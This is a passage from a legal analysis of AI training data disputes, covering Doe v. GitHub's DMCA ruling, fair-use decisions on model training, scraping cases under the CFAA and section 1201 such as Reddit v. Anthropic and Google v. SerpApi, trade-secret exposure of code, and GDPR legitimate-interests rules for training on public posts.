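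The panel was addressing the "output" theory, under which Copilot breaks the law when it produces a programmer's code without the notices. The panel reasoned that Copilot's answer is a new work that never contained the author's name or license, so Copilot hasn't removed them from anything. *Doe v. Github* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported GitHub in the case, quotes the new test, which is that plaintiffs must allege that defendants "removed or altered [copyright management information] from copies of existing protected works".

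It is odd to call an exact copy of Doe 5's test a new work. Someone who crops a photographer's name out of a picture and saves the result has also made a new file that never contained the name, yet that is a typical violation of section 1202(b). The difference must be in how the copy was made. The person cropping the picture starts with a file that carries the name, while Copilot generates text from its parameters without opening the original. CCIA notes that, under the ruling, close similarity can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed the information from an existing copy. But even an exact match isn't enough without facts pointing to removal.

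The programmers also tried to argue an "input" theory, that the companies removed the notices earlier, while preparing or training on the code. This theory fits the court's test much better, because a developer that deletes license headers from downloaded files is altering existing copies. But the panel held that the programmers had forfeited the theory, meaning they had lost the right to rely on it. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, they hadn't given the court enough notice that they wanted to pursue it.

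Other programmers could still bring an input claim. They would need evidence of what a company did to the files before training, which outsiders rarely have. They would also have to show that the company knew, or had reason to know, that deleting the notices would help or conceal infringement. If training is fair use and the model never outputs the code, it is hard to see what infringement the deletion would help or conceal.

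### What the programmers and the EFF wanted

In the *Appellants' Reply Brief* (2025), the programmers' lawyers at the Joseph Saveri Law Firm denied that their clients were asking for a general right to be credited, and maintained that the companies had removed information from existing works. The programmers' wider complaint was that many of them had asked only for attribution in return for their code, and Copilot's makers charged for a product that could leave it out. A user who receives the code without a notice also can't comply with the licence, because she doesn't know there is one.

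The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) criticises default data collection but sided with GitHub in this case, filing a brief with Public Knowledge, another advocacy group. Writing for the EFF in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) welcomed the ruling as a win for internet users and programmers. The EFF was concerned that the claim would turn a narrow rule into a new source of copyright liability. Programmers constantly write code that resembles other code, and section 1202 allows damages of $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation. If leaving a name off similar work were a violation, the law could punish people who had never seen the original.

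This is a good reason not to treat similarity as removal. It is less convincing when a tool outputs a long, distinctive passage that its makers know was in the training data. But the programmers could have challenged that kind of copying with an ordinary infringement claim, for which courts already have rules on how much similarity is too much.

### What remains of the case

Two contract claims remain in the district court because they weren't part of the appeal. One alleges that Copilot's output breaches the open-source licenses, and the other concerns the sale of licensed code. Neither side is known to have asked the Ninth Circuit for a rehearing.

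Even if the programmers win, the case may not decide whether training needs a licence. Judge Tigar noted in 2023 that they had complained in general terms about training but hadn't alleged that it breached the licences. Their contract claim was about missing notices in the output. He therefore didn't consider GitHub's argument that its Terms of Service already allowed the training.

Those terms let GitHub store, copy and analyze users' code to provide its service, "including improving the Service over time". GitHub could argue that Copilot is such an improvement. A programmer who uploaded her code in 2015 could reply that improving a hosting service didn't then mean building a separate paid product with OpenAI. The terms can't cover code whose owner never agreed to them, such as a project that a stranger copied to GitHub from another site.

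Anthropic cited the Doe v. GitHub ruling the next day against music publishers who had made a similar claim over song lyrics, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). The publishers also want the court to rule that Anthropic infringed 499 lyrics through training and Claude's output. Both sides' motions, including their arguments on fair use, were due to be heard on October 21, 2026.

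### What courts have decided about fair use

No US appeals court has decided whether training a generative model on code is fair use, and the closest rulings concern books and legal summaries. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training Claude on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not. The authors who sued hadn't alleged that Claude reproduced their books for users. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated copies.

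Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but for a narrower reason. He thought that training on books without permission would often be illegal, because a model could flood the market with competing works, but the authors suing Meta hadn't produced enough evidence of that harm. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that they asked him in June 2026 for permission to appeal, arguing that judges had already reached different conclusions on the question.

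The copyright owner won in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. Ross, a start-up, wanted to build a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages from court opinions, and took many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. On September 29, 2026, Judge Montgomery-Reeves wrote for the Third Circuit that this was not fair use, because Ross had used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Thomson Reuters' and hoped to compete with it directly. The court upheld the trial court's finding of infringement for 2,243 headnotes.

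The Third Circuit's ruling for Thomson Reuters against Ross was the first by a US appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. But the judges stressed that Ross's search engine, unlike a generative model, only returned passages from existing opinions. A company that trains a coding assistant on a rival's closed-source code would be in a position much like Ross's. Training on millions of free libraries is different because most of their authors have no sales to lose. The main exception is a developer who offers code free under the GPL and sells a separate licence to companies that don't want to share their own code. She may lose income if a model can write equivalent code for those companies.

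Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges got the merger doctrine wrong. Under this doctrine, copyright doesn't protect an expression if there are only a few ways to express the idea. The doctrine matters even more for code, since there may be only two or three sensible ways to write a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. A programmer who finds her version of that function in a model's output probably has no claim, whatever her licence requires.

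### Memorised text as a copy

In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court went further than the American courts, holding that the parameters of an OpenAI model contained song lyrics and that this was itself a copy under copyright law, even though nobody could find the words by reading the parameters. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over nine German songs whose lyrics ChatGPT could reproduce in response to simple prompts. The court also held OpenAI, not the users, responsible for the output.

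OpenAI had relied on the European exception for text and data mining. The court accepted that this exception can cover copies made to analyse a work, but not a lasting copy inside the model. A European programmer whose code a model has memorised could therefore have a claim even if she never reserved her rights. OpenAI could still appeal when the court ruled. A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it, because the model didn't store them.

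The two rulings concerned different models and different laws, so they don't necessarily conflict. Both depended on whether the model contained the work, a factual question that memorisation tests can help answer. The Munich reasoning would help developers whose code was widely copied much more than the owner of a file that appeared once.

### Three pieces of code

Suppose Copilot gives a user 40 lines from a library under the MIT license, without the author's name. In the Ninth Circuit, the author can't win under section 1202(b) just by showing that her name is missing. She could sue for infringement or breach of the license, but the MIT license requires the notice only in "all copies or substantial portions" of the software. She would have to show that the 40 lines are a substantial portion and original enough for copyright to protect. GitHub could argue fair use. The user may also have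 infringed by pasting the lines into a product, even without knowing that the library existed.

If the 40 lines come from a GPL project, the whole model might have to be open source, as some programmers would argue, but only if a court treated it as a copy or derivative of the project and the company passed it on. The Munich ruling supports treating a model this way only for code that it has memorised. Publishing the parameters for download would probably count as passing the model on, but the GPL's share-alike condition doesn't cover a company that keeps the model on its own servers and sells access. The AGPL might, if a court accepted that the model was a modified version of the program. Even if the licence did apply to the model, a court would be more likely to award damages or forbid further distribution than to order the company to publish it. The user faces a more immediate risk, because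 if she ships a closed product containing the GPL code, the code's owner can demand that she comply with the licence or remove the code.

Private code has no public licence for a company to rely on. Skadden suggests that owners of proprietary code may be able to argue that training itself was an infringing use, an argument that was difficult for the programmers in *Doe v. GitHub* to make. Fair use is also harder to establish for unpublished work. In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled against a magazine that had printed extracts from President Ford's memoirs before the book came out, and gave considerable weight to the author's right to decide when to publish. Congress later clarified that using unpublished work can still be fair.

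An owner's claim depends largely on how the company got the code. An owner who used Copilot on an individual plan and didn't opt out has licensed GitHub to train on the code that passed through it, but a client whose freelancer exposed the code this way has not. If an agent uploaded the whole repository without permission, the stored copy may infringe copyright even if no model ever trains on it, and the owner may also have a trade-secret claim. A claim about training is harder because the owner has to prove that the training happened.

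## Scraping behind logins and technical barriers

A company can break US law by getting past a website's barriers even if copyright law would let it copy what it finds there. Fair use is a defense only to copyright claims, not to claims that a company broke a contract or entered a computer system without permission. Platforms have therefore begun suing AI companies and their suppliers over how they accessed the data.

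### Terms, robots.txt, CAPTCHAs and logins

Access is authorized when the owner of a computer system permits it. A website owner can limit that permission by forbidding automated copying in the terms of use, or by using robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay out, but neither prevents access. A rate limit blocks visitors who request too many pages too quickly, and a CAPTCHA is a puzzle that is easier for people to solve than for programs. These obstruct bots but leave the pages open to everyone else, whereas a login closes them to anyone without an account.

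Different laws apply to these barriers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, the main federal law on computer misuse, forbids obtaining information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. Contract law enforces terms that both sides accepted. The DMCA, which is also the basis for the missing-notices claim against Copilot, forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works (Section 1201). Trespass to chattels, an old claim for interfering with someone's belongings, can cover bots that overload a server. In a 2003 case about a former Intel employee's mass emails, California's Supreme Court ruled that the owner must show that the system was damaged or impaired, not just that the messages were unwelcome.

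| Barrier | How a scraper gets past it | Main US claim | Main difficulty for the website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term of use | Ignores it | Breach of contract | Showing that the scraper agreed, and that copyright law doesn't displace the claim |
| Line in robots.txt | Ignores it | None of its own, though it can show that the scraper knew it was unwelcome | The file doesn't block anything |
| Rate limit or CAPTCHA | Spreads requests over many addresses or imitates a person | Section 1201, or trespass if the traffic harms the servers | Showing that the barrier protects copyrighted works with their owners' permission, or that the servers suffered |
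| Login | Uses a stolen, borrowed or fake account | CFAA, often with a contract claim | A valid account may make the access authorized |

Trade-secret law can apply whatever the barrier, because it depends on the information and on how someone obtained it.

In December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein ruled that crawling a site in defiance of its robots.txt file doesn't violate section 1201, and compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign. The ruling came in a suit against OpenAI by Ziff Davis, the publisher of PCMag and IGN. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (Sookman, 2025) describes it as the first such decision in AI copyright litigation. Ziff Davis's claims about copying continued.

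### Van Buren and hiQ

The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a license plate in a database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to open the database, whatever his reason. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down. The majority warned that under the government's reading, an employee who read the news on a work computer could be a criminal. In a footnote, the Court declined to decide whether only technical barriers can make access unauthorized or whether a contract can too.

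The Ninth Circuit applied this reasoning to scraping in *hiQ v. LinkedIn*. hiQ took data from public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which of their staff might leave. LinkedIn told it to stop in 2017 and tried to block its bots. hiQ sued and won a temporary order that let it continue. The Ninth Circuit upheld that order for the second time in April 2022, finding that the CFAA probably doesn't apply to pages anyone can open without a password, since those pages have no gate.

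The hiQ ruling was preliminary and hiQ eventually lost, though people often cite the case as if it had made scraping public pages legal. In November 2022 the trial judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, although hiQ still had some defenses left. It settled the next month, accepting a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn. It also conceded liability under the CFAA, including for contractors who had used fake accounts to view password-protected pages. The settlement doesn't bind other courts, so the case still gives scrapers of open pages a good argument against CFAA claims, but it gives them almost no protection against contract claims.

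### The Bright Data cases

A contract binds only people who accept it, and only for what it covers. Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped data, had Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta sued it for breaking the sites' terms. In January 2024 Judge Edward Chen ruled that the terms didn't forbid scraping public pages while logged out. Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in, and dropped the case.

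Judge William Alsup dismissed X's complaint against the same company in May 2024, for different reasons. He found that federal copyright law preempted, or displaced, X's claims over the copying and sale of posts. X's users own the copyright in what they write, and they give X only a non-exclusive license. Alsup reasoned that if X could forbid everyone else to copy the posts, it would have a private copyright system without fair use. He dismissed X's claims about access to its servers because X hadn't adequately alleged any harm to them.

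### Reddit v. Anthropic

Reddit sued Anthropic on June 4, 2025, alleging that Anthropic's bots scraped its forums to train Claude, according to Crowell & Moring's *Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted*. The suit relies mainly on Reddit's user agreement and makes five claims under California law: breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass to chattels, interference with Reddit's contracts with its users, and unfair competition. The bots allegedly visited Reddit 100,000 times, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*.

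Anthropic's main defense so far is that federal copyright law preempts Reddit's state-law claims because they are really about copying, and it moved the case to federal court on that basis. If Anthropic is right, Reddit has a serious problem, because its users own the copyright in most of the posts and Anthropic could plead fair use. A state claim survives preemption if it has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. On March 30, 2026, Judge Trina Thompson decided that all five claims had one, such as the limits on how and why visitors may access the site, and sent the case back to state court.

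Her order supports Reddit less than it appears to, because it decided only which court should hear the case, and federal judges must send a case back to state court if they have any doubt about that. As Rijo notes, she wrote that the court "finds" Anthropic bound by Reddit's user agreement, but she was working from Reddit's complaint, before Anthropic had to answer it. Anthropic's lawyer called the contract "an allegation of a bargain". On August 12 the two sides argued about preemption again, for nearly two hours, before Judge Harold Kahn of the San Francisco Superior Court, as Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026) reported.

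### Google v. SerpApi

Google launched an anti-bot system called SearchGuard in January 2025. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026) explains that SearchGuard challenges unfamiliar visitors by sending them a short program to run. An ordinary browser runs it without the person noticing, but mass scrapers usually fail the challenge. Google alleges that SerpApi, a Texas company that sells Google's search results, disguises its queries as human ones and shares each solved challenge with many other browsers.

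Google sued SerpApi in December 2025 under section 1201, which allows damages of $200 to $2,500 per act of circumvention. SerpApi calculated that the minimum damages would be $7.06 trillion by Google's count of those acts, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). That implies about 35 billion acts. SerpApi argues that it supplies only what anyone can see in a browser, and that Congress wrote the law to stop DVD and software piracy.

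Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's suit on July 20, 2026. She permanently dismissed the claims about search pages of links and facts, because such pages may contain nothing that copyright protects. Some results also show a Knowledge Panel, an information box that can include a licensed photograph. The claims about those results failed because section 1201 requires the barrier to operate "with the authority of the copyright owner", and Google hadn't said what its licenses allowed. The judge accepted that Google could bring the suit and that imitating human visitors could count as circumvention.

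Google renewed its claims against SerpApi in August, citing its license from Reddit, agreements with two unnamed partners, and its own privacy policy. The contract with one of those partners required "commercially reasonable efforts" to protect the licensed material, according to PPC Land's *Google's SerpApi case forces its licensing deals into the open*. SerpApi replied, in *Google tried again. We're moving to dismiss their claims a second time*, that Google had named only two specific works, a 1921 photograph of Babe Ruth and a 1951 photograph of Willie Mays, and that neither was still under copyright.

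The judge dismissed Google's new complaint against SerpApi on November 9 and gave Google until November 30 to amend it. The case would end permanently if Google missed that date, according to *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (Schwartz, 2026). Schwartz also notes that the judge never ruled SerpApi's scraping lawful.

### Reddit v. SerpApi and Perplexity

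Reddit had more success in New York with a claim under the same law about the same barrier. In October 2025 it sued SerpApi, two other scraping suppliers and Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine. Reddit alleges that Perplexity used SerpApi to collect Reddit posts from Google's results and then used those posts to answer questions.

According to Reddit's complaint, as reported in Daring Fireball's *Reddit Files Lawsuit Accusing ‘Data Scraper’ Companies of Stealing Its Information* (2025), Reddit created a test post (a canary to trace retrieval) that only Google's crawler could reach, and Perplexity was showing its contents within hours. If Reddit's account is correct, the post very probably reached Perplexity through Google, but the test doesn't show which supplier fetched it or that anyone trained a model on it.

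SerpApi argued that SearchGuard can't control access to pages that it leaves open to people. Perplexity argued that buying scraped data isn't circumvention and that too many steps separated it from the alleged wrongdoing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit’s ‘Daisy Chain’ Site-Scraping Claims* (2026). On July 31, 2026, the court let the main section 1201 claims continue against both companies. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the judge compared SearchGuard to a face-recognition lock that opens a house for residents but not for other visitors. The comparison is a little generous to Reddit, since SearchGuard admits any person. Reddit had alleged that Perplexity ran the queries itself.

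The judge dismissed the unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims as preempted, although Judge Thompson had let similar claims stand against Anthropic. In considering whether Reddit had suffered an injury, the judge in this case gave weight to its "deletion" feature. The feature lets people discuss subjects such as addiction and fertility knowing that they can remove a post later, but a scraper's copy remains after the user deletes the original.

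The New York and California rulings partly conflict. In New York, the court found it plausible that Reddit had authorized SearchGuard, based on Reddit's user agreement and its contract with Google. In California, Gonzalez Rogers later held that the Reddit license, as Google described it, didn't show that the copyright owners had authorized it. Some of the difference may come from what each company alleged, and Reddit also owns the copyright in tens of thousands of posts it wrote itself. Courts also disagree about whether circumvention has to be connected to copyright infringement to create liability. If it doesn't, a scraper could be liable for getting past a CAPTCHA even when it makes fair use of the text.

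At this stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation, so none of these judges has determined what SerpApi or Perplexity did. The New York case was still active in November 2026.

### When source code is a trade secret

Companies that keep their code private can also rely on trade-secret law. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers code that has economic value because other people don't know it and can't readily work it out. The owner must also have taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The code for a standard login form wouldn't qualify, but a bank's fraud-detection rules might, even if the surrounding program is mostly open-source libraries.

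Reasonable measures don't have to be perfect. In 1970, after photographers flew over a half-built DuPont chemical plant in Texas to record its layout, a federal appeals court held that DuPont didn't have to put a roof over the site to protect its secret. For code, the usual measures are private repositories, access limited to the people who need it, confidentiality agreements, and rules about which AI tools staff may use. A firm that lets former contractors keep copies of its code will find it harder to show that its measures were reasonable.

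Trade secret law forbids obtaining a secret by improper means, such as theft, deception or breach of a duty, but it permits reverse engineering and independent invention. Scraping can be improper even when each item is open to the public. In *Compulife v. Newman*, competitors used a bot to collect more than 43 million life-insurance quotes from a website where anyone could request one. The Eleventh Circuit ruled in 2020 that taking so many quotes could amount to misappropriating the database behind them, and in 2024 it upheld a judgment for Compulife. Few owners of ordinary web pages could make this argument, because it relied on Compulife having kept the database itself secret.

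### Pasted and briefly exposed code

An owner who discloses a trade secret to someone with no duty to keep it confidential can lose trade secret protection, as the Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). The effect of pasting code into an AI tool therefore depends heavily on the provider's terms. If a business contract promises confidentiality and rules out training, using the tool is much like showing the code to any other supplier. A consumer account that allows training is far riskier, because the owner has let the provider keep the code and train on it. The owner could still argue that the code is a trade secret, because a copy on one company's servers doesn't make it generally known.

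An employee who pastes the code without permission complicates this further. Samsung could say that it never agreed to disclose its source code to OpenAI. But it had just allowed staff to use ChatGPT, and a court would want to know what rules came with that permission. A developer whose coding agent uploaded the whole repository without telling her has a better argument, since she never decided to share the unread files.

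In a 2004 case about code for unlocking DVDs, a California appeals court said that a trade secret can survive publication on the internet if the publication is obscure or short-lived enough that competitors don't learn of it. The DVD code had already spread to so many websites that it was no longer secret. For the repositories that Lasso found in Bing's cache, whether any secrets survived would depend on how long each repository was public and who copied it.

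Owners should act quickly after such a mistake. Under the federal law, someone who receives a secret by accident can be liable for using it if they knew, or had reason to know, about the mistake before they materially changed their position. A crawler's operator who ignores a warning received before training begins has a weak defense. If training has already finished, the operator could argue that the warning came too late.

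### Who should control public posts

In *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping*, Google's general counsel, DeLaine Prado, makes the company's case for strict barriers. She accuses SerpApi of reselling content that Google licenses from others and of disregarding the wishes of the websites in the search results. Google also has to pay for answering the automated queries. Reddit can add that its licensed partners accept conditions on how they use posts, while an anonymous scraper accepts none.

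But the platforms also earn money from controlling access. Google reportedly pays Reddit about $60 million a year, and Google's own business depends on copying other people's pages. Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google’s Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, argues that these suits let platforms charge for access to the open web, and that they target AI companies but shut out everyone else too. He objects that Reddit doesn't own its users' posts and that SerpApi was scraping Google, not Reddit. According to Novaknown, Meredith Rose of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks Google has talked itself "into a little bit of a corner", because to win it must argue that its search results are full of other people's copyrighted work.

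Rivals often can't buy the same access. Google's Custom Search service allows at most 10,000 queries a day, no longer accepts new customers and closes on January 1, 2027. SerpApi charges about $9 to $25 per thousand searches, compared with Google's $5, so its customers are evidently paying for volume that Google won't sell them.

Researchers and archives also face legal and technical barriers to scraping, and have less money to deal with them. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had scraped posts to study hate speech on the platform. A judge dismissed the suit in 2024, finding that X mainly wanted to punish the group for its criticism. In August 2025 Reddit said it would let the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine save little more than Reddit's home page, because AI companies had been taking Reddit posts from the archive.

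The platforms' best argument is that people who delete their posts never agreed to a permanent copy. This is a good reason to require anyone who copies posts to honor later deletions, but not to limit access to companies that can afford a license. A platform could give researchers free access if they honor deletions too. Archives are harder to accommodate because they often exist to preserve what people later remove.

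### A private repository, a members-only forum and a paywalled page

The CFAA clearly applies when someone uses a leaked access token to download a private repository, and the owner can probably sue for theft of trade secrets too. If the owner instead opened the repository in a coding agent, *Van Buren* makes a CFAA claim difficult over the files she asked it to read, even if the provider later trains on them against its promises. The provider was allowed to have those files and misused them, so she would need to rely on contract and trade-secret law. For files that the agent uploaded without her knowledge, she could argue that the provider was never authorized to access them. The provider would reply that she installed the program and gave it access to the folder.

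A members-only forum with free registration is less protected from scraping than it looks. A scraper that joins under a false name has agreed to the forum's terms and could be sued for breach of contract, though it could argue, as Anthropic does, that copyright law displaces the claim. It is less clear that the scraper has violated the CFAA, because the forum gave it an account. The forum can strengthen its position by closing the account and sending a written demand to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company violated the CFAA when it kept entering Facebook through its customers' accounts after receiving such a demand, even though the customers had agreed. However, if a member reposts a private thread on an open page, a crawler that copies it from there hasn't bypassed any barrier.

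For a paywalled article, the answer depends on whether the paywall is enforced by the server or the browser. Some news sites send the full text to every visitor and hide it with a script that runs in the browser. A crawler that doesn't run scripts receives the whole article without doing anything unusual. The Atlantic reported in November 2025 that Common Crawl had collected large numbers of paywalled articles this way, but Common Crawl denied going behind paywalls. The CFAA is a poor fit when the server sends the page to everyone. Section 1201 might apply. A publisher that owns its articles wouldn't have Google's difficulty over authority, but it would have to persuade a court that such a script effectively controls access.

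If the server sends the text only to subscribers, the publisher has a much stronger case against anyone who breaks in. A scraper that uses a real subscriber's password is harder to classify. A New York federal court held in 2004 that using someone else's valid password isn't circumvention under section 1201, because the barrier worked as designed. The publisher could still try a CFAA claim against the scraper, and it could sue the subscriber for sharing the password.

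## Personal data law: legitimate interests and the right to object

Crawling can break European law even if it breaches no contract and bypasses no technical barrier, because the GDPR covers personal data on open web pages. Anyone who uses such data needs a legal basis. For AI training, that basis is usually legitimate interests rather than consent, which is why Meta could tell its European users in 2025 that it would train on their public posts unless they objected.

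### The six legal bases

Article 6 of the GDPR lists six grounds for using personal data, and an organization needs only one. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, says in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that none ranks above the others.

| Legal basis | When it applies | Could it cover AI training? |
|---|---|---|
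| Consent | The person has actively agreed | Yes, but a crawler can't ask the people on a page |
| Contract | The organization needs the data to deliver what the person signed up for | Rarely, since a chatbot can answer a question without training on it |
| Legal obligation | A law requires the use | No law requires a company to train a model |
| Vital interests | Someone's life is at stake | No |
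| Public task | A public body is doing its official work | Perhaps for a public research institute |
| Legitimate interests | The organization has a lawful aim, needs the data for it, and people's rights don't outweigh it | Yes, and most AI companies rely on it |

People can withdraw consent for any reason. When a company relies on legitimate interests instead, people have only the weaker right to object under Article 21 of the GDPR. They must give grounds relating to their own situation, and the company may refuse if it can show compelling grounds that override theirs.

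### The test applied to Meta

In March 2024, Meta told its lead regulator, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, that it wanted to train on adults' public posts. It planned to start that June, postponed after regulators raised concerns, and announced in April 2025 that training would begin on May 27. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer association, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an injunction, which the court refused on May 23.

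The judges had to decide whether Meta had a legitimate aim, whether it needed the posts to pursue that aim, and whether users' rights outweighed Meta's interest. The first question was the easy one. A legitimate aim must be lawful, clearly stated and real, and the EDPB gives building a conversational assistant, which Meta wanted to develop and sell, as an example.

Using data is necessary only if no less intrusive method would work as well. Meta argued that it needed the posts to teach its model about regional customs. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, Meta also persuaded the court that it had considered alternatives such as synthetic (computer-generated) data and found them less suitable. The consumer association replied that Meta hadn't proved this.

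The court's answer on necessity can be challenged because, even if Meta needs European posts, it may not need those of everyone who did not object. The Austrian privacy group noyb, led by the lawyer Max Schrems, argued that Meta would have plenty of material to train its AI in Europe's languages even if only a tenth of its users agreed. Nobody has publicly tested this claim, and volunteers might write differently from other users, but a full trial could examine it.

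The court weighed Meta's interest against users' rights mainly by looking at the consequences for users and what they could reasonably expect. BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR* explains that the judges saw no risk of additional harm from disclosing posts that were already public. They also gave weight to Meta's safeguards. Users could object or make their posts private, and Meta partly removed or broke up identifiers such as names and phone numbers before training. heise online's *Cologne ruling* notes that this processing didn't make the data anonymous and left faces in photos visible.

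The court found that users could expect AI training from June 2024, when Meta announced its plans. BDK Advokati reports that the court couldn't establish such an expectation for earlier posts, but it let Meta train on them anyway. This is surprising because, under the GDPR's preamble, people's interests may prevail when they don't expect a further use of their data. Someone who posted a photo in 2012 therefore had a good argument against its use.

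The ruling is also limited in scope. The judges made only the summary review that an injunction requires. Loschelder (2025), another law firm, notes that their decision on the injunction is final, but a full trial could end differently. The association had also limited its request to public posts, so the court didn't decide whether Meta could lawfully train on people's conversations with its AI assistant, as it also planned to do.

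Regulators were divided. Germany's federal data protection commissioner called the decision "unbelievable", according to heise online. The Irish regulator had recommended more safeguards and let the training go ahead, but told Meta to report in October 2025 on how well the safeguards worked.

### What Meta's objection form could do

When Meta first announced the training in 2024, its objection form asked users to explain how the processing affected them. noyb filed complaints in eleven countries, partly because it considered the form too difficult. In 2025, Meta notified users in the app or by email with a link to a much simpler form, which no longer required a reason. Users with several unlinked accounts had to object separately for each one.

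This went further than Article 21 requires. The EDPB counts an unconditional opt-out, offered before training starts, as an extra safeguard in a company's favor. Users who objected before May 27 could keep their posts out of training from the beginning, but a later objection could affect only future training.

Meta's objection form did much less for people named in other users' posts. A user who objected could still appear in a friend's post, and Meta's notice warned that it might process such information. Suppose a woman who has never used Facebook appears in her cousin's public wedding photo, with a caption giving her name and employer. Meta has no way to notify her, and she has no account from which to object. Meta had a separate form for people whose information came from others, but she would first have to learn that the post existed. Her easiest remedy is to ask her cousin to make the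 post private.

### When a model counts as anonymous

After training, a company may argue that the GDPR no longer applies because a model holds only numbers. Hamburg's data protection commissioner similarly argued in July 2024 that a language model doesn't store personal data. The EDPB rejected this as a general rule in December 2024. It said personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, so regulators have to examine each model.

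A model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are "insignificant" for every person in the training data: that someone could extract personal data about that person, and that a user could obtain such data through ordinary questions, even by accident. A model that protects almost everyone but readily outputs one man's phone number isn't anonymous.

Regulators should consider all the means that anyone is "reasonably likely" to use to extract personal data from a model, including their cost and the technology available. The cheap attack on ChatGPT by Nasr and colleagues, whose study the EDPB cites, would presumably qualify, but an attack that took billions of years wouldn't. Passing a company's own tests shows only that a model resists the attacks those tests covered. A model that anyone can download also needs stronger protection than one that only a few employees can use.

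### Safeguards that count

If a model isn't anonymous, or the question is whether the company could lawfully train it at all, safeguards can tip the balance. The EDPB's suggestions include:

- replacing names and email addresses with invented ones
- waiting between collecting data and using it, so that people have time to object
- letting people have data erased even when the law doesn't require it
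- leaving out websites that refuse crawlers through robots.txt
- keeping a list of people who don't want a crawler to collect their data from particular sites

None of these measures is compulsory in every case, and those that the GDPR already requires don't count in a company's favour. France's regulator, the CNIL, published more practical guidance in June 2025. The CNIL accepts that companies can rely on legitimate interests for AI training, including on scraped pages, but expects them to exclude sites whose owners clearly object to scraping.

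The robots.txt suggestion gives some weight in privacy law to a file designed for website owners, but it doesn't help a person named on someone else's site.

### When the training was unlawful

If a company trained a model without a valid legal basis, a regulator can fine it, make it retrain the model, or order it to delete part of the dataset. In serious cases, the regulator can order it to delete the whole dataset or the model, if that is proportionate.

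Whether anyone may keep using an unlawfully trained model depends largely on whether it is anonymous. If it still contains personal data, the unlawful training counts against the company when a regulator assesses the model's later use. Another business that adopts the model, even for free, can't assume that the developer followed the law. It must make reasonable checks, such as whether the data came from a breach or whether a court has already ruled against the developer.

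The EDPB considers that the GDPR doesn't apply to running a truly anonymous model, even if the training was illegal. This gives companies a reason to remove personal data, but it could also let a company profit from data it had no right to use. Regulators can still punish the original training, so that risk depends largely on whether they do.

### X's Grok and OpenAI's fine

In August 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission took X to the Irish High Court after the company began training Grok on users' posts without notifying them. On August 8, X agreed to suspend its use of public posts it had collected from European users between May 7 and August 1. It made the commitment permanent on September 4, and the case ended without a ruling on whether the training had been lawful.

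That same day the Irish regulator asked the EDPB for the opinion on AI models, because national regulators had no common position. In April 2025 the Irish regulator opened a formal inquiry into X's use of public posts to train Grok.

Italy's data protection regulator went further, announcing a €15 million fine against OpenAI in December 2024. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis. The fine also covered poor transparency, an unreported data breach and missing age checks. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed. A court in Rome suspended it in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. The annulment removed Europe's most prominent penalty over chatbot training, but it doesn't in itself establish that the training was lawful.

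In both countries, regulators got companies to change their practices before a court settled the law. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, and OpenAI responded with clearer notices and a form for objecting to training.

### The digital omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing the companies' position into the GDPR. The proposed Article 88c, part of a package of changes to EU technology laws called the "digital omnibus", would have let companies rely on legitimate interests to train and operate AI, subject to conditions, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*.

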